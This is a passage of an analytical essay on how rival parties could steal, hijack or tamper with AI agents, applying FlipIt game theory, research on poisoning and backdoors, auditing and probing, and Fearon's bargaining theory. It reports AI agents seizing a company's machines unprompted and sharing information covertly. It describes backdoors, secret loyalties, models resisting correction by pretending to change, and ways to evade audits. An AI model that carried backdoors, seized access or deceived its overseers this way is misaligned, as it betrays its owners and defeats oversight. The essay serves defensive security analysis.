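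According to International Business Times, the agents also used a package-management system as an unofficial message board, where models in separate tests shared information and continued one another's work. The victim was a company, not a rival agent, but the case shows that AI agents can seize machines and accounts from an organisation that knows a great deal about AI, even when no human has ordered them to.

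### FlipIt, a game of secret takeovers

How much a hijack is worth depends on how long it lasts. The best-known model of this problem is a game in *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), by four computer scientists including Ronald Rivest. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by paying a cost. Neither sees the other move, and a player finds out who held the resource only by making a move of its own. Each player's payoff is

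share of time in control − cost of a move × moves per unit of time

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals, starting at random times. Suppose Alder resets its keys every day and Birch breaks in every two days. Birch arrives on half of all days, at a random time of day, and holds the keys until the next reset, which is half a day later on average. Birch therefore has control 25 per cent of the time, and Alder keeps 75 per cent before costs. If the owner moves at least as often as the attacker, its share is 1 − a/(2d), where a is the attacker's rate of moves and d is the owner's. In this example, a = ½ and d = 1 per day, which gives 0.75.

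If the attacker moves more often than the owner, the owner's share of control falls to d/(2a), where d and a are the rates at which the owner and the attacker move. An owner that resets weekly while the attacker breaks in daily keeps control only 7 per cent of the time.

Resetting more often helps only up to a point, because each reset interrupts Alder's work. If each interruption loses Alder the equivalent of one hour of control, daily resets reduce its payoff from 75 to about 71 per cent. Hourly resets would raise its control to 99 per cent, but the interruptions would cancel the whole gain.

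In the long run, control depends on whose moves take fewer resources. Van Dijk and colleagues work out how often each player moves when neither would gain by changing its rate. Suppose a reset uses resources that Alder values at an hour of control, and a break-in uses resources that Birch values at five. By their formulas, Alder resets every ten hours, Birch attacks every 50, and Alder has control 90 per cent of the time. If those values are swapped, Birch has control 90 per cent of the time. If Alder resets slightly more often than every ten hours, Birch gains less from each break-in than it uses up, so it does best to stop attacking. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise owners to make resets easy, for example by running software on virtual machines that they can quickly replace with clean ones.

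If Birch learns the schedule of Alder's regular daily resets, it can break in just after each one and have control nearly all the time. A hijacked copy might well tell Birch when the next reset is due. Alder can prevent this by choosing reset times at random. If it resets once a day on average and Birch attacks every day, Alder keeps control about 37 per cent of the time, however much Birch knows about past resets. Regular resets would have kept 50 per cent against a Birch that did not know the schedule. *QFlip* (2019) develops a player that learns when to move by trial and error, and an AI attacker might well do the same.

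Passwords also favour the attacker because Birch can find out whether Alder has changed a stolen password by trying to log in, while Alder can't tell from changing it whether anyone had stolen it. This easy check lets Birch try to break in again soon after every reset, even an unpredictable one, so Alder has to rely on the time and effort that each new break-in takes.

### Where FlipIt fits AI agents badly

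The game assumes that every move succeeds. But restarting a copy may not return control to Alder, as the OpenClaw agents that kept the hostile text through five restarts show. *FlipIt* mentions a variant in which the owner can choose an easier repair that defeats only simple attacks or a harder one that always works. For an AI agent, the harder repair would mean rebuilding the copy from files that the attacker could not have changed. This would erase the copy's memory and unfinished work, and would not close the route Birch used to get in.

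*BG-FlipIn* (2025) notes that FlipIt also treats the resource as a single whole that a player cannot partly control, but Alder has 100 copies. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension called FlipThem, in which an attacker has to seize either every resource or just one of them. Suppose Birch holds each of ten copies a quarter of the time, independently of the others. It holds at least one of them 94 per cent of the time, but all ten at once only about one time in a million. Holding one copy is enough to get Alder's secrets if every copy knows them, but Birch will almost never stop Alder from striking back by this method, because that requires holding every copy at once.

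A shared key removes that protection, much as a shared flaw does. If one key controls all 100 of Alder's copies and Birch holds it a quarter of the time, Alder cannot retaliate during that time.

A more basic difficulty is that the payoff in FlipIt is a share of time. That makes sense for spying on a company or using its computers, where each hour of access is worth about as much as the next. In a conflict, one hour may matter more than the rest of the year. An attacker with control only 5 per cent of the time could wait for one of its short spells of control and then strike. The owner's control during the other 95 per cent would help little, unless the attacker needed longer than one spell to do serious damage.

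### Speed, scale and control

A large, sudden and well-controlled hijack may be hard to carry out. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that covert operations, including hacking, face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity combines how badly it affects each target with how many targets it reaches. Control covers the systems the attacker has entered and the effects it produces through them. Improving one tends to worsen the others.

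The trade-off comes from the need to stay hidden in systems that somebody else built. Attackers need time to learn how a system works, and if they hurry, they make mistakes that reveal them. The more systems they enter, the more likely a victim is to notice. A Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in 2010 because the worm had spread far beyond the Iranian plant it was meant to damage. Discovery usually ends the operation because, as Maschmeyer notes in a summary for Lawfare, the victim can then revoke the attacker's credentials, repair the flaws and remove the hostile software.

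Maschmeyer tested the argument on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and concluded that the evidence supported it. The cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey disputed his view that these operations have limited use. In a reply, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that such operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. If this holds for AI agents, hijacking would be least reliable when Birch most needs it, for example at the start of a war.

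The AgentWorm experiments show a similar trade-off between spread and control. When agents passed on the hostile text in their own words, it weakened with every step, from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion, and the chains of infection grew shorter. When they passed on a link or a package instead, the content stayed intact, but every infection depended on a source that Alder could block.

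AI agents could weaken the trade-off by shortening the slow preparation. Part of the delay may come from human organisations. An article in War on the Rocks blames US Cyber Command's slowness on a structure inherited from the National Security Agency, where operations take months or years, rather than on the technology. A stolen copy of Alder's model would also help Birch, which could practise hijacking it on its own machines with no risk of Alder noticing. Birch would still have to learn about Alder's network, and while Birch's copies probed that network, Alder's copies could watch it just as constantly. Neither FlipIt nor Maschmeyer's argument was written with AI agents in mind, so it is unclear which side would gain more from greater speed.

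The trade-off also matters less when the attacker does not need to hide for long. If Birch seizes a fleet of drones during a battle, Alder will probably notice within minutes, but by then the drones may have fired on Alder's positions. Noticing also does little to help Alder if Birch has locked Alder out by changing the keys or has physically captured the machines.

Retaking command also does not undo what the attacker did while in control. A hijacked copy may already have sent the weights to Birch, and if Birch changed the weights Alder still has, Alder may not find the change. An hour of control over a copy that can access the weights could therefore harm Alder more than a month of control over a hundred copies that can't.

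## The case that tampering is the gravest, and whether it can stay hidden

If Birch uses its hour of control to alter Alder's weights, the damage outlasts the hijack. Alder can cancel the stolen key and restart every copy, but they all restart from the altered weights, so the copies it assigns to investigate have the same fault as the rest.

Banerjee and Aarne make the fullest case for taking tampering as seriously as theft. They begin with an invented scenario set in 2028, when AI agents write about 95 per cent of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers get poisoned text into the training data of one popular coding agent. The agent then leaves subtle security holes in its code when it recognises signs of American software, but rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code for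 nine months before the developer discovers the tampering. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the unsafe, and the country has to rewrite years of software.

An owner that knows about a theft can prepare for a stronger rival, and an owner that notices a hijack can stop relying on the hijacked copies. But in the tampering scenario, the owners keep relying on the agent because nothing seems wrong. One alteration reaches every copy, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each bank or ministry. Discovering the tampering does further harm, because it casts doubt on everything the agent has written.

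### Sabotage and subversion

Sabotage, in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or more expensive to run. Suppose Birch makes each of Alder's 100 copies 20 per cent worse. Alder's force falls from 100 to 80, as it would if Birch had destroyed 20 copies. If Birch instead makes each copy need 25 per cent more computing, Alder's machines can run only 80 copies, which also reduces its force to 80. Under Lanchester's square law, losing copies is worse than losing quality. Sabotage therefore works like delayed destruction, and Alder may not learn of the loss until it needs the missing strength.

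Stuxnet is the best-known historical example. Banerjee describes how the worm, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while it showed the operators normal readings. An engineer whose centrifuges break while every instrument looks normal has reason to suspect the machines or the staff before the control software. The worm could keep doing damage only while the plant was running, so the attackers needed the operators to trust the readings.

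Banerjee can name only one other sabotage operation of this kind between states, the CIA's flawed bomb designs for Iran. He suspects that the public never hears about the most successful operations, because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicize them. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that sabotage is rare.

The simplest form of subversion is a systematic bias. A model that always underrates Birch's forces, for example, would lead Alder into fights it should avoid. Backdoors and secret loyalties are harder to notice than a bias, which shows up whenever someone asks about its subject. A model with a secret loyalty can also decide for itself when and how to help the attacker.

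| Kind of tampering | Effect on the owner's forces | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Like destroying copies, with a delay | Lower test scores or higher running costs |
| Subversion by bias | Copies work at full strength but reach skewed conclusions | Repeated questions on the subject of the bias |
| Subversion by backdoor | Full strength until the signal, then the copies fail or serve the attacker | Finding the signal, or examining the model's internal activity |
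| Subversion by secret loyalty | The copies work for the owner until they can do more for the attacker | Realistic tests in which the two sides' interests conflict |

A backdoor or a secret loyalty resembles a delayed hijack. The balance stays at 100 to 50 in Alder's favour until the copies change sides, and then Birch may gain all of them at once, since they share the same weights. Birch also doesn't have to keep breaking in, as players of FlipIt do, because resetting keys doesn't change a model's weights. But it gets little use from the copies while it waits.

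Banerjee and Aarne regard secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat, although they thought the models of early 2026 lacked the intelligence and awareness to scheme for an attacker. Banerjee expects a secretly loyal model's best plan would be to behave well for a long time and pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to train. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data* similarly places the start of catastrophic danger at the point when AI systems match human experts at AI research.

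### How little poisoned text is enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

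The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The researchers got a similar result when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

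Producing gibberish on a signal would be enough to disable Alder's forces, but it is much simpler than working for Birch. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German faded slowly under further clean training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

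*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) fills part of this gap. The researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean training to turn the models into agents that could run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a program of the attacker's choice when it saw a certain kind of file path. Such paths could occur naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker would not have to send a signal.

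The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test request. The largest agent ran the attacker's program at least once for 93 per cent of the requests, the middle one for 52 per cent and the smallest for 13 per cent. When the signal was made of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant, the largest agent ran the program for only 10.5 per cent. Because one success in 32 tries was enough, 93 per cent could mean as little as an 8 per cent chance per try. At that rate, an attacker could not rely on the backdoor to command one particular copy, but would probably reach at least one of a hundred. On ordinary requests without the signal, the poisoned agents almost never ran the program, and they scored as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

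Hu and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, some 240 times as many as the 420,000 in the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the program. Teaching a model to carry out a harmful action often therefore seems to take far more text than teaching it to output gibberish, though a small amount has some effect. The attack succeeded more often on larger agents, which is worrying, but all the agents were tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

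*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting text in public discussions to make models favour one named thing over another. Here, the effect of size ran the other way. After clean training in following instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect of the planted text, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. One possible explanation is that a general preference influences the model's everyday answers, which clean training can change, whereas a backdoor does nothing during clean training, leaving little to correct.

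Evidence from models in public use is similarly mixed. Banerjee looked at the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites with millions of articles aimed at the programs that collect text for AI, and found no good evidence that it has changed what models learn in training. But he also reports that xAI's Grok 4 dropped its safeguards when a user typed a phrase containing a security researcher's nickname. The researcher had posted on X many ways to defeat such safeguards, and Grok had trained on posts from the site. Nobody seems to have planned this, so a large commercial model can acquire a backdoor from public text by accident.

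### Testing the model from outside

Whether Alder can find a backdoor by testing its model depends mostly on how often the signal appears. If one input in a thousand contains it, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly include it. If one input in a billion contains it, a million random tests have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

Birch therefore has to choose between reach and secrecy. Banerjee doubts that his own coding scenario is realistic, because a backdoor that reacts to all American software would probably be discovered before release. A backdoor that reacts to one obscure phrase is easier to hide but works only where the phrase appears. This limit matters less if Alder's copies read messages from outside, because Birch can send them the phrase when it wants to. Banerjee adds that if many agents run on the same model, one triggered agent could pass the phrase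 on to the others.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that planted loyalties have already passed audits conducted from outside the model. Auditors do better when they can also study the model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. But the teams knew there was a hidden aim to find, and Alder would not know that about its own model.

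### Looking inside the model and its data

Auditors can also use a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise from a model's internal activity what the model is about to do. Banerjee and Aarne report that methods which look inside a model can often detect backdoors that outside tests miss. They cite 2024 research at Anthropic in which simple probes could tell almost perfectly when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves and had not tried to hide them from probes, whereas Birch might.

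A probe that works this way raises the alarm only when the signal arrives, which may be months after the tampering. It could still save Alder's forces if Alder can stop a copy before it acts. Birch would then do better to choose a harmful act that a copy can finish in a moment, such as sending out a password.

Screening the training data could stop the poison earlier, but the filter has to be extremely good. If 250 documents are enough and a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker needs to publish 250,000 for about 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne work through a similar case for an imaginary model with five trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's text would need to make up only about 0.0003 per cent of the total to get past such a filter. A stricter filter would catch more poison but also throw away good data, making the model worse.

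Some poisoned data contains nothing for a filter to recognise. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers instructed one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when the two models started from the same base model. Text written by its own copies is therefore the most dangerous for Alder to train on, since one altered copy could influence the next version of the model without leaving any visible trace in the data.

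Alder could also run all its training data through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the signal is in the data, this would reveal the signal and its effect. But as Banerjee points out, the check would take a great deal of computing, and Alder would have to be sure that nobody had changed its stored data since training. Alder would also have to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which is less of a problem if only a few kinds are dangerous.

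### Backdoors that nobody can efficiently find

There are mathematical reasons to think that some backdoors are impossible to find by any search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The bank can test the program as much as it likes and will find it accurate.

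For any such program, the company can build in a backdoor that the bank can't find by submitting applications and looking at the results. To find even one application on which the altered program gives a different result from the original, the bank would have to break a digital signature of the kind that protects online payments. Seeing some of the doctored applications wouldn't help the bank create new ones.

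The result is stronger for two simple kinds of model. Even with the complete model and all the training data, the bank cannot tell whether there is a backdoor, because the company has tampered only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which most cryptographers believe.

These results concern programs that sort inputs into categories, and the stronger one covers only networks far simpler than a language model. They show that an auditor who finds nothing has not proved that a model is clean, but they don't show that Birch could hide a backdoor in Alder's weights from an auditor with full access.

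Birch would also need the right kind of access. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples, some of which pair the signal with the desired response. From those examples, the model has to learn the rule for recognising the signal. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

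Kaneko's result would help Alder more after an attack than before one. Recovering the rule takes examples of the signal, and Alder may have none until Birch starts using it. After that, Alder could learn to block both new versions of the signal and those it had already seen. If Birch had broken into the training system or written the backdoor directly into the weights, Kaneko's proof would not apply.

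### Why tampering may fail

In a May 2026 post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. Some of his reasons would help Alder against Birch, though he doesn't claim that defenders have an advantage over attackers.

An attacker usually wants to know whether its tampering succeeded, so it needs a way to detect the loyalty it planted, and the defender may find the same method. An owner with at least as much computing power as the attacker could also plant loyalties in its own test models and learn what traces they leave. Banerjee calls this a weak argument because it shows only that a method of detection might exist.

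The defender also has a short list of suspects. Banerjee counts about 25 people who would be high-priority beneficiaries of a secret loyalty at an American developer. Alder may have only one serious rival, Birch, so it can concentrate on realistic tests in which helping Birch would hurt Alder. It can also compare the work of models from different developers, since a single attacker is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. This works only if Alder has access to other models good enough to check its own, but Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest.

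His other two reasons apply better to a company guarding against its own employees than to an agent facing a rival. He suggests monitoring what employees ask AI researchers to do, because a human attacker would probably have to describe the plan in plain language. Birch would give its instructions on its own machines, where Alder can't see them. He also notes that a company can dismiss an employee caught planting a loyalty and then retrain the model with more confidence. Alder can't dismiss Birch, which could try again even after Alder repaired the breach.

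Birch may also be unable to test a backdoor in place. An attacker who poisons public text does not know whether the text survived the owner's filters or had the intended effect. An attacker with inside access can check the model at the time but may not know how later training will change it. If Birch sends the signal to find out, Alder may notice. Birch could test in private on a stolen copy of Alder's weights, but the results are out of date once Alder retrains.

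Retraining may erase the tampering. In Banerjee's example, an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The loyalty then has to survive three months of legitimate training, so he argues that the attacker would also have to teach the model to resist correction, for instance by pretending to have changed. The attacker could avoid this by planting the loyalty at the end, but developers keep training their models after release. If each major retraining had a 30 per cent chance of erasing a backdoor, the backdoor would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving five.

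It is unclear how realistic a figure like 30 per cent is. Researchers at Anthropic showed that some backdoors survive standard safety training, and Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived three stages of clean training. But the German-language backdoor faded, and so did most of the effect of the planted discussions. An attacker who needs a backdoor to last for years would run a considerable risk of it fading.

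Sabotage is easier to discover than subversion because it lowers performance. Developers save versions of a model during training and record how well each one does, so a sudden drop stands out. An attacker can avoid notice by keeping the drop small, but then gains little. If sabotage makes Alder's copies 3 per cent worse, Birch gains about as much as it would by destroying 3 per cent of them.

There are ways around this limit. Banerjee notes that sabotage can harm real work without lowering test scores, and that a developer who does see a drop may not be able to tell what caused it. He also wouldn't be surprised if companies in a hurry skipped the checks. Alder has a further problem, because ordinary tests don't measure how well its copies would fight Birch. A model could lose most of its skill at defending networks and still do well on tests of mathematics and programming.

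### Finding the last clean version

If Birch has replaced the file of weights that Alder's machines load, recovery is fairly easy, because Alder can detect the swap with a checksum and restore the original. Alder has to keep checking while the model is in use, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, and store the record of checksums somewhere Birch can't change it.

Recovery is much harder if the fault entered during training. Alder then has to go back to a version from before the tampering and repeat the training that followed. Suppose Alder saved a version every week for a year and has learned what signal triggers the backdoor. It can test a version from the middle of the year to see in which half the backdoor first appeared, then split that half the same way. Six tests would narrow the 52 versions down to the first one with the backdoor.

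However, the fault may predate the first version that fails the test. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the models rarely obeyed the signal straight after initial training on poisoned text. The backdoor appeared only after clean training had taught them the format of conversations with users. A saved version can therefore pass the test and still become a backdoored agent later. To be safe, Alder would need to find the poisoned text or go back to before it entered the data.

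Good records shorten the search. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers keep signed records of each saved version and the data behind it, in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. A complete record of every training step would be ideal, but it would need an enormous amount of storage. Retraining the model to see whether the weights match doesn't work well either, because training runs differ slightly even when nobody has interfered.

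Alder might be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can spoil a signal that depends on small changes. But an attacker who expects the noise can design a signal that survives it, and heavy noise can make the model useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that removing a backdoor without detecting it is possible for tasks with certain mathematical properties. An agent that guards networks and negotiates with rivals probably does few tasks with those properties.

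Replacing the weights also doesn't repair the software, reports and training data for the next model that the altered copies may have written. If they helped train their successors, Alder has to check whether the successors are compromised too. It would be unwise to have copies of the suspect model do the checking, so Alder needs an older model, a model from another developer or human experts.

The balance of forces after recovery depends on the age of the clean version. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of thieves and owners, that the quality of Alder's model doubles every year. If Alder falls back on a version that is six months old, its force drops from 100 to 71. With a nine-month-old version, which the developer in the 2028 scenario might need, it drops to 59. With a year-old version it drops to 50, the same as Birch's. If Alder discovers the tampering late, it may therefore lose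 its lead even if Birch never sends the signal.

### Doubt as a weapon

Fear of tampering can do some of the same damage without any tampering. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Birch has altered Alder's model. Alder runs a test that catches 95 per cent of altered models but raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of clean ones. If the test raises an alarm, the chance that the model was altered is 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28 per cent, so most alarms would be false.

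If Alder switches to its six-month-old version while it investigates a false alarm, it loses 29 per cent of its force until the investigation ends. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists the disruption from replacing and rechecking models among the harms of this kind of attack, and a false alarm causes much of the same disruption. Ignoring an alarm is also dangerous, because a 28 per cent chance that Alder's forces serve the enemy is high.

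Birch could exploit this by leaving false evidence of a break-in, such as a suspicious login to the machines that store Alder's weights. That might be much easier than planting a backdoor that survives retraining. If Alder responds by withdrawing its best model, Birch has weakened Alder without altering the model. If Alder gets used to false alarms and stops responding, Birch can tamper with the model more easily.

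Alder can keep using a model it doesn't fully trust. Banerjee and Aarne recommend methods that assume the model may be compromised, such as monitoring its actions, limiting it to narrow tasks and isolating it from important systems. For example, Alder could let a suspect copy keep sorting email but take away its password to the power grid. A false alarm would then do much less harm, but Alder would still need something it trusts to guard the grid in the meantime.

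## How each compromise affects bargaining, crises and deterrence between rivals

Once Birch has compromised Alder's forces, it must decide whether to tell Alder. If it says nothing, Alder keeps bargaining as though it were well ahead. If Birch reveals the compromise, Alder may concede more, but it may also repair the damage. Birch's better choice depends on whether it used theft, hijacking or tampering, and what it chooses largely determines whether the two rivals fight.

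### Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever go to war, given that both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid those losses. Nobody knows the outcome beforehand, but a deal can still be better for both sides than the gamble of war. In one of Fearon's examples, two people can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

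The same reasoning works for any odds. Let p be the chance that the first side wins a prize worth 1, and let c and d be the first and second sides' costs of fighting. Fighting is worth p − c to the first side and 1 − p − d to the second. Both prefer a deal to fighting if it gives the first side more than p − c and less than p + d, a range of width c + d. This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided.

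Fearon finds two good explanations for why rational rivals might miss these deals. One side may know something about its own strength or determination that the other does not, and may gain by lying about it. Or both may see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He gives less weight to a third explanation, that the prize cannot be divided, because rivals can usually compensate each other with payments or concessions on other issues.

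Fearon treated each state as a single rational actor, a description that may fit an AI agent better than a government. But an agent that can restart its copies and does not care about damage to anyone else might expect to lose little in a war. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war would then be narrow and easy to miss.

### An owner that overrates itself

Two rational rivals with the same information should agree on who would probably win. Rivals normally disagree because each side knows its own forces best. After a hidden hijack or tampering, however, Birch knows something about Alder's forces that Alder does not. After a hidden theft, Alder is right about its own forces but underrates Birch's. In all three cases, Alder overestimates its chance of winning.

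Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two forces combined. With 100 against 50, Alder's chance is two in three. Birch can cut it to one in two by stealing the weights (100 against 100), hijacking 25 copies (75 against 75) or planting a fault that disables 50 (50 against 50). If Alder doesn't notice, it still believes its chance is two in three.

Suppose the two now bargain over a prize worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. Alder thinks fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to Birch, so it demands 0.8 and expects Birch to accept the remaining 0.2. Birch knows fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it refuses. They fight, and each gets 0.4 on average, a combined loss of 0.2. If Alder had known the true odds, it would have demanded only 0.6, and Birch would have had no reason to refuse.

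There is room for a deal only if Alder overrates its chance of winning by no more than the total cost of the war, which is 0.2. Here Alder overrates its chance by exactly that much. It thinks fighting is worth 0.6 to itself, and Birch knows fighting is worth 0.4 to Birch, so only a split of 0.6 to 0.4 gives both sides as much as they expect from fighting. If Alder's error were smaller, more splits would be acceptable to both, but Alder would still miss them if it always demanded the most it thought Birch would accept.

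Alder may suspect a compromise and still not change its demand. If Alder demands 0.6, Birch accepts whether or not it has compromised Alder's forces. If Alder demands 0.8, it gets 0.8 when its forces are sound and a war worth 0.4 to it when they aren't. The larger demand gives Alder more on average if it thinks the chance of a compromise is below 50 per cent. In the earlier example of a test for tampering, an alarm left a 28 per cent chance that Birch had altered the model, so Alder would still demand 0.8 and accept a 28 per cent risk of war.

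### Whether Alder would believe an announcement

If Birch tells Alder about the compromise, Alder may not believe it, because a rival that had compromised nothing could make the same claim to try to raise its share from 0.2 to 0.4. Fearon shows that when announcements don't themselves affect either side's payoff, the side making the demand asks for the same amount whatever its rival announces, unless it picks its demands at random. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

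So Birch has to offer proof. A theft is easy to prove, because Alder can ask Birch to send back a randomly chosen stretch of Alder's weights. A correct answer shows that Birch has the file, but not that it has enough chips to run many copies. Birch can prove a hijack by making a copy act on its command, and tampering by setting off the fault in a few copies. Both demonstrations help Alder find the compromise, and Alder may treat either as an attack.

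Japan faced the same difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and they refused repeated Japanese offers of compromise. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. He had good reason for confidence, because Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not use this knowledge in the talks, because Russia would not have believed claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have given away its advantage. A thief can convince Alder and keep its advantage after explaining it, but Birch may lose its advantage from tampering if it does the same.

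### Announcing each compromise

After Birch proves a theft, Alder corrects its estimate to 0.5 but can't take the file back. If Alder still makes the offers, it offers 0.4, which is what Birch would get by fighting. If the two share the savings from peace equally, each gets 0.5 and Birch gains by disclosing the theft. After disclosure, Alder will close the route that Birch used and may retrain its model. But Birch still has the stolen model, so a deal is possible.

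If Birch proves it has tampered with Alder's forces, Alder repairs the fault and its chance of winning returns to 0.7. Alder then offers Birch 0.2, or 0.3 if they share the savings from avoiding war. Birch can get 0.4 by keeping quiet and fighting, so it does that. Alder would prefer a deal at the true odds, which could give it 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it gets from war. They can't reach that deal because Birch can't prove the tampering without prompting the repair.

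Birch might try to avoid this by announcing the fault in the middle of a crisis, when Alder has no time for repairs. Alder would then have to bargain with a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and they might agree on half each. But a week later, with its forces repaired, Alder would value fighting at 0.6 and have a reason to break a deal that gives it only 0.5. Birch can foresee this, so Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can trust replaces the problem of hidden information.

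A hijack falls between theft and tampering because its effect depends on how much of its advantage Birch keeps once Alder knows. If Birch has only been feeding instructions to Alder's copies, Alder can restart them clean, and the result is the same as for tampering. If Birch has taken a fleet of drones, it can announce the capture and keep them. With equal sharing, Birch does better by announcing the hijack if it would keep more than half of its advantage.

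| Compromise | What Alder can undo once it knows | Birch's share after announcing, if Alder sets the terms | Birch's share after announcing, if they share the savings equally | Birch's average from silence and war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Very little | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hijacking | Some or all of it | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tampering, fully repaired | All of it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

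The row for tampering assumes a perfect repair. If Alder instead has to fall back on a model that is six months old, its force drops to 71 against Birch's 50, and Birch's chance of winning is about 0.41. With equal sharing, Birch would then do about as well by announcing as by fighting. If the last clean version is nine months old, Birch would get about 0.46 and would do better to announce. Tampering that reaches far back into Alder's training is therefore easier to use in bargaining than a fault Alder can fix quickly, at least until Alder has trained a new model.

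### Hiding and revealing a secret advantage

States face the same choice with secret weapons. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, describe a trade-off between using a secret capability for political advantage and protecting its usefulness in war. Rivals may find ways to blunt a capability once it is revealed, but *Conceal or Reveal* notes that while it stays hidden they are unaware of the real balance of power and unimpressed by it. Earlier work mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities, but Green and Long think this needs qualifying for long peacetime competitions. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it may be possible to duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it.

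Alder can do less to counter a stolen model than a planted fault, because it can't recover the model but can usually repair the fault. Having several ways into Alder's network also helps Birch. If Birch has only one, revealing it would probably mean losing its access, but if it has ten, it can reveal one to make Alder worry about the rest.

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), Gartzke and Lindsay contrast hacking with nuclear weapons. Nuclear states can reveal their missiles because a rival that knows about them still can't stop them all. This openness makes the balance of power easier to judge and lowers the risk of war by mistake. Hacking needs secrecy because a victim that learns of an attack can take countermeasures. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyberattacks are more useful to carry out than to threaten. A state that secretly hacks a rival's nuclear command system gains an advantage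 it can't reveal, while the rival may go on making threats with a deterrent that no longer works.

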